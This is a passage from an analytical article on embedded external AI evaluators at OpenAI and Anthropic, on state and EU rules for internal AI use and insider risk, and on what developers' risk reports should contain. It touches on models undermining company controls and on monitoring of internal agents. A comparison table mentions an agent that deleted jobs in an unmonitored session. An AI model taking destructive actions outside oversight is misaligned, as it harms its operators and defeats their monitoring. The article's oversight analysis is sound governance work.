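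Apollo's agreement is the most relevant to internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. One of the team's questions is whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI's controls while staff were using the models. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, as thezvi notes. That is an improvement on the summer pilot. Transluce's assignment lasts six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

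thezvi also observes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Nor do the published scopes include dishonest employees or executives.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can request redactions only in limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

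METR may also tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This gives Anthropic a reason to remove little. METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

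| | OpenAI pilot, July and August | Apollo at OpenAI, from November | METR at Anthropic, from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two | Six | Six |
| Length | Three weeks | Four months | No end date announced |
| Access | Code, documents and some technical staff | Selected models, data, monitoring records and approved staff | Broadly that of Anthropic's risk teams |
| Publication | Broad summary, with redactions by OpenAI | Two reports, with redactions on request | No prior approval, with redactions in limited categories |
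| Can assessors disclose redactions? | Not independently | They can explain the effect on their conclusions | Yes, including whether they agree |

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company, because banks get teams of inspectors with decades of practice behind them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He has a point about volume, since Anthropic runs so many agents that six people can only look where they expect to find something. METR is also there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas bank inspectors answer to a regulator with legal powers.

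For security purposes, outside assessors are insiders too. Reuters reports that AI companies worry evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. A company should record assessors' sessions like everyone else's, but it shouldn't let managers read the records to find out what the assessors suspect. A reviewer who answers to the board could handle any flagged sessions.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from a research centre on AI governance, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months and clear routes for raising urgent problems. The areas it recommends assessing first include the monitoring of internal agents and the permissions those agents have. Assessors who examine these will read many of the records needed to search for dishonest staff, so adding planted theft tests would take them little extra work.

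### What three sets of rules require

Governments have also started to ask about internal use. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to plan for its risks and report on them. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rules | Duties on internal use | Duties on insiders | Who receives the reports | Start |
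|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks from internal use, and send summaries of the risk assessments, normally every three months | Explain how the company protects unreleased weights from people inside as well as outside | California's Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Broadly the same as California, after amendments in 2026 | Broadly the same as California | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
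| EU Code | Assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, and describe this in a report on the model | Set a security goal that covers insider threats, and vet people who could reach unreleased weights | The European Commission's AI Office | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The main duties in SB 53 apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their summaries of internal risk don't become public, because the law exempts them from requests for state records. This makes it easier for companies to be frank, but outsiders can't tell whether they have been.

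Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a company to read its employees' prompts, and ordinary theft may fall outside both. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, so an engineer's sale of a training method to a rival would probably not appear in any summary. Even the theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53 only if it leads to death or injury. The European Code is considerably stricter on theft by staff, because a company should tell the AI Office about a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

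The Code also asks companies to give their boards, or an equivalent body, responsibility for assurance that risk management works. An internal audit department would be a natural way to provide it. The Code is vaguer about external evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for them to have "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Both six days of access and permanent access could therefore qualify.

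A company can also be sued under much older laws. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests adequately. The suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. If the state wins, poor monitoring could become expensive even for companies that file their reports on time.

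### What a good report would contain

A company could satisfy these rules by writing in a few paragraphs that it takes insider risk seriously. A guide published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, recommends doing more. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes a single report format that would satisfy all three sets of rules. Whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that this use is safe. The timing matters because staff can have a model well before the public hears of it. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before then.

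The guide treats insiders as a separate source of harm and lists indicators for each of three risk factors, all of which must be present for harm to occur. Means, motive and opportunity fit this structure well. Maheshwari and colleagues intend the insider indicators mainly for confidential submission to regulators. That seems right, since a public list of what the monitor misses would help a thief, while a regulator needs more detail than a promise that monitoring is "robust".

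Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is one of the more candid reports a developer has published. The middle column of this table applies the guide's approach to staff misuse, using the measurements described above. The last column shows what is publicly known about Anthropic's report.

| Subject | What a good report would say about insiders | Anthropic's August 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Means | What a dishonest employee could do with the model, and how many people can use it with safeguards off | Explains which filters separate two versions of the same model |
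| Opportunity | Who can reach the weights, and what share of sessions the company records | Lists protections for the weights, but withholds some of the caveats |
| Motive | How the company vets people with risky access, in totals that identify nobody | No published figures |
| Test results | Planted cases caught and missed, sample sizes and response times | No published detection rate for staff misuse |
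| Failures | Incidents, including those that monitoring missed | Includes the agent that deleted jobs in an unmonitored session |
| Remaining risk | Which attackers the controls would not stop | Says the protections for weights are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders |

Anthropic does best on the last two rows, which companies have the most reason to leave out. An admission that a determined insider could probably get past the protections is more useful to a regulator than another list of controls. The report is weakest on measurement. It describes Anthropic's controls but not how often anyone has tested them against a malicious insider. Anthropic may have told regulators more in private.

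Outside review has the same bias. METR published reviews of the report's sections on misaligned models and automated research. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by models, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and published its opinion of the redactions. Nobody appears to have published a similar review of how well Anthropic or any other developer would catch a dishonest staff member.
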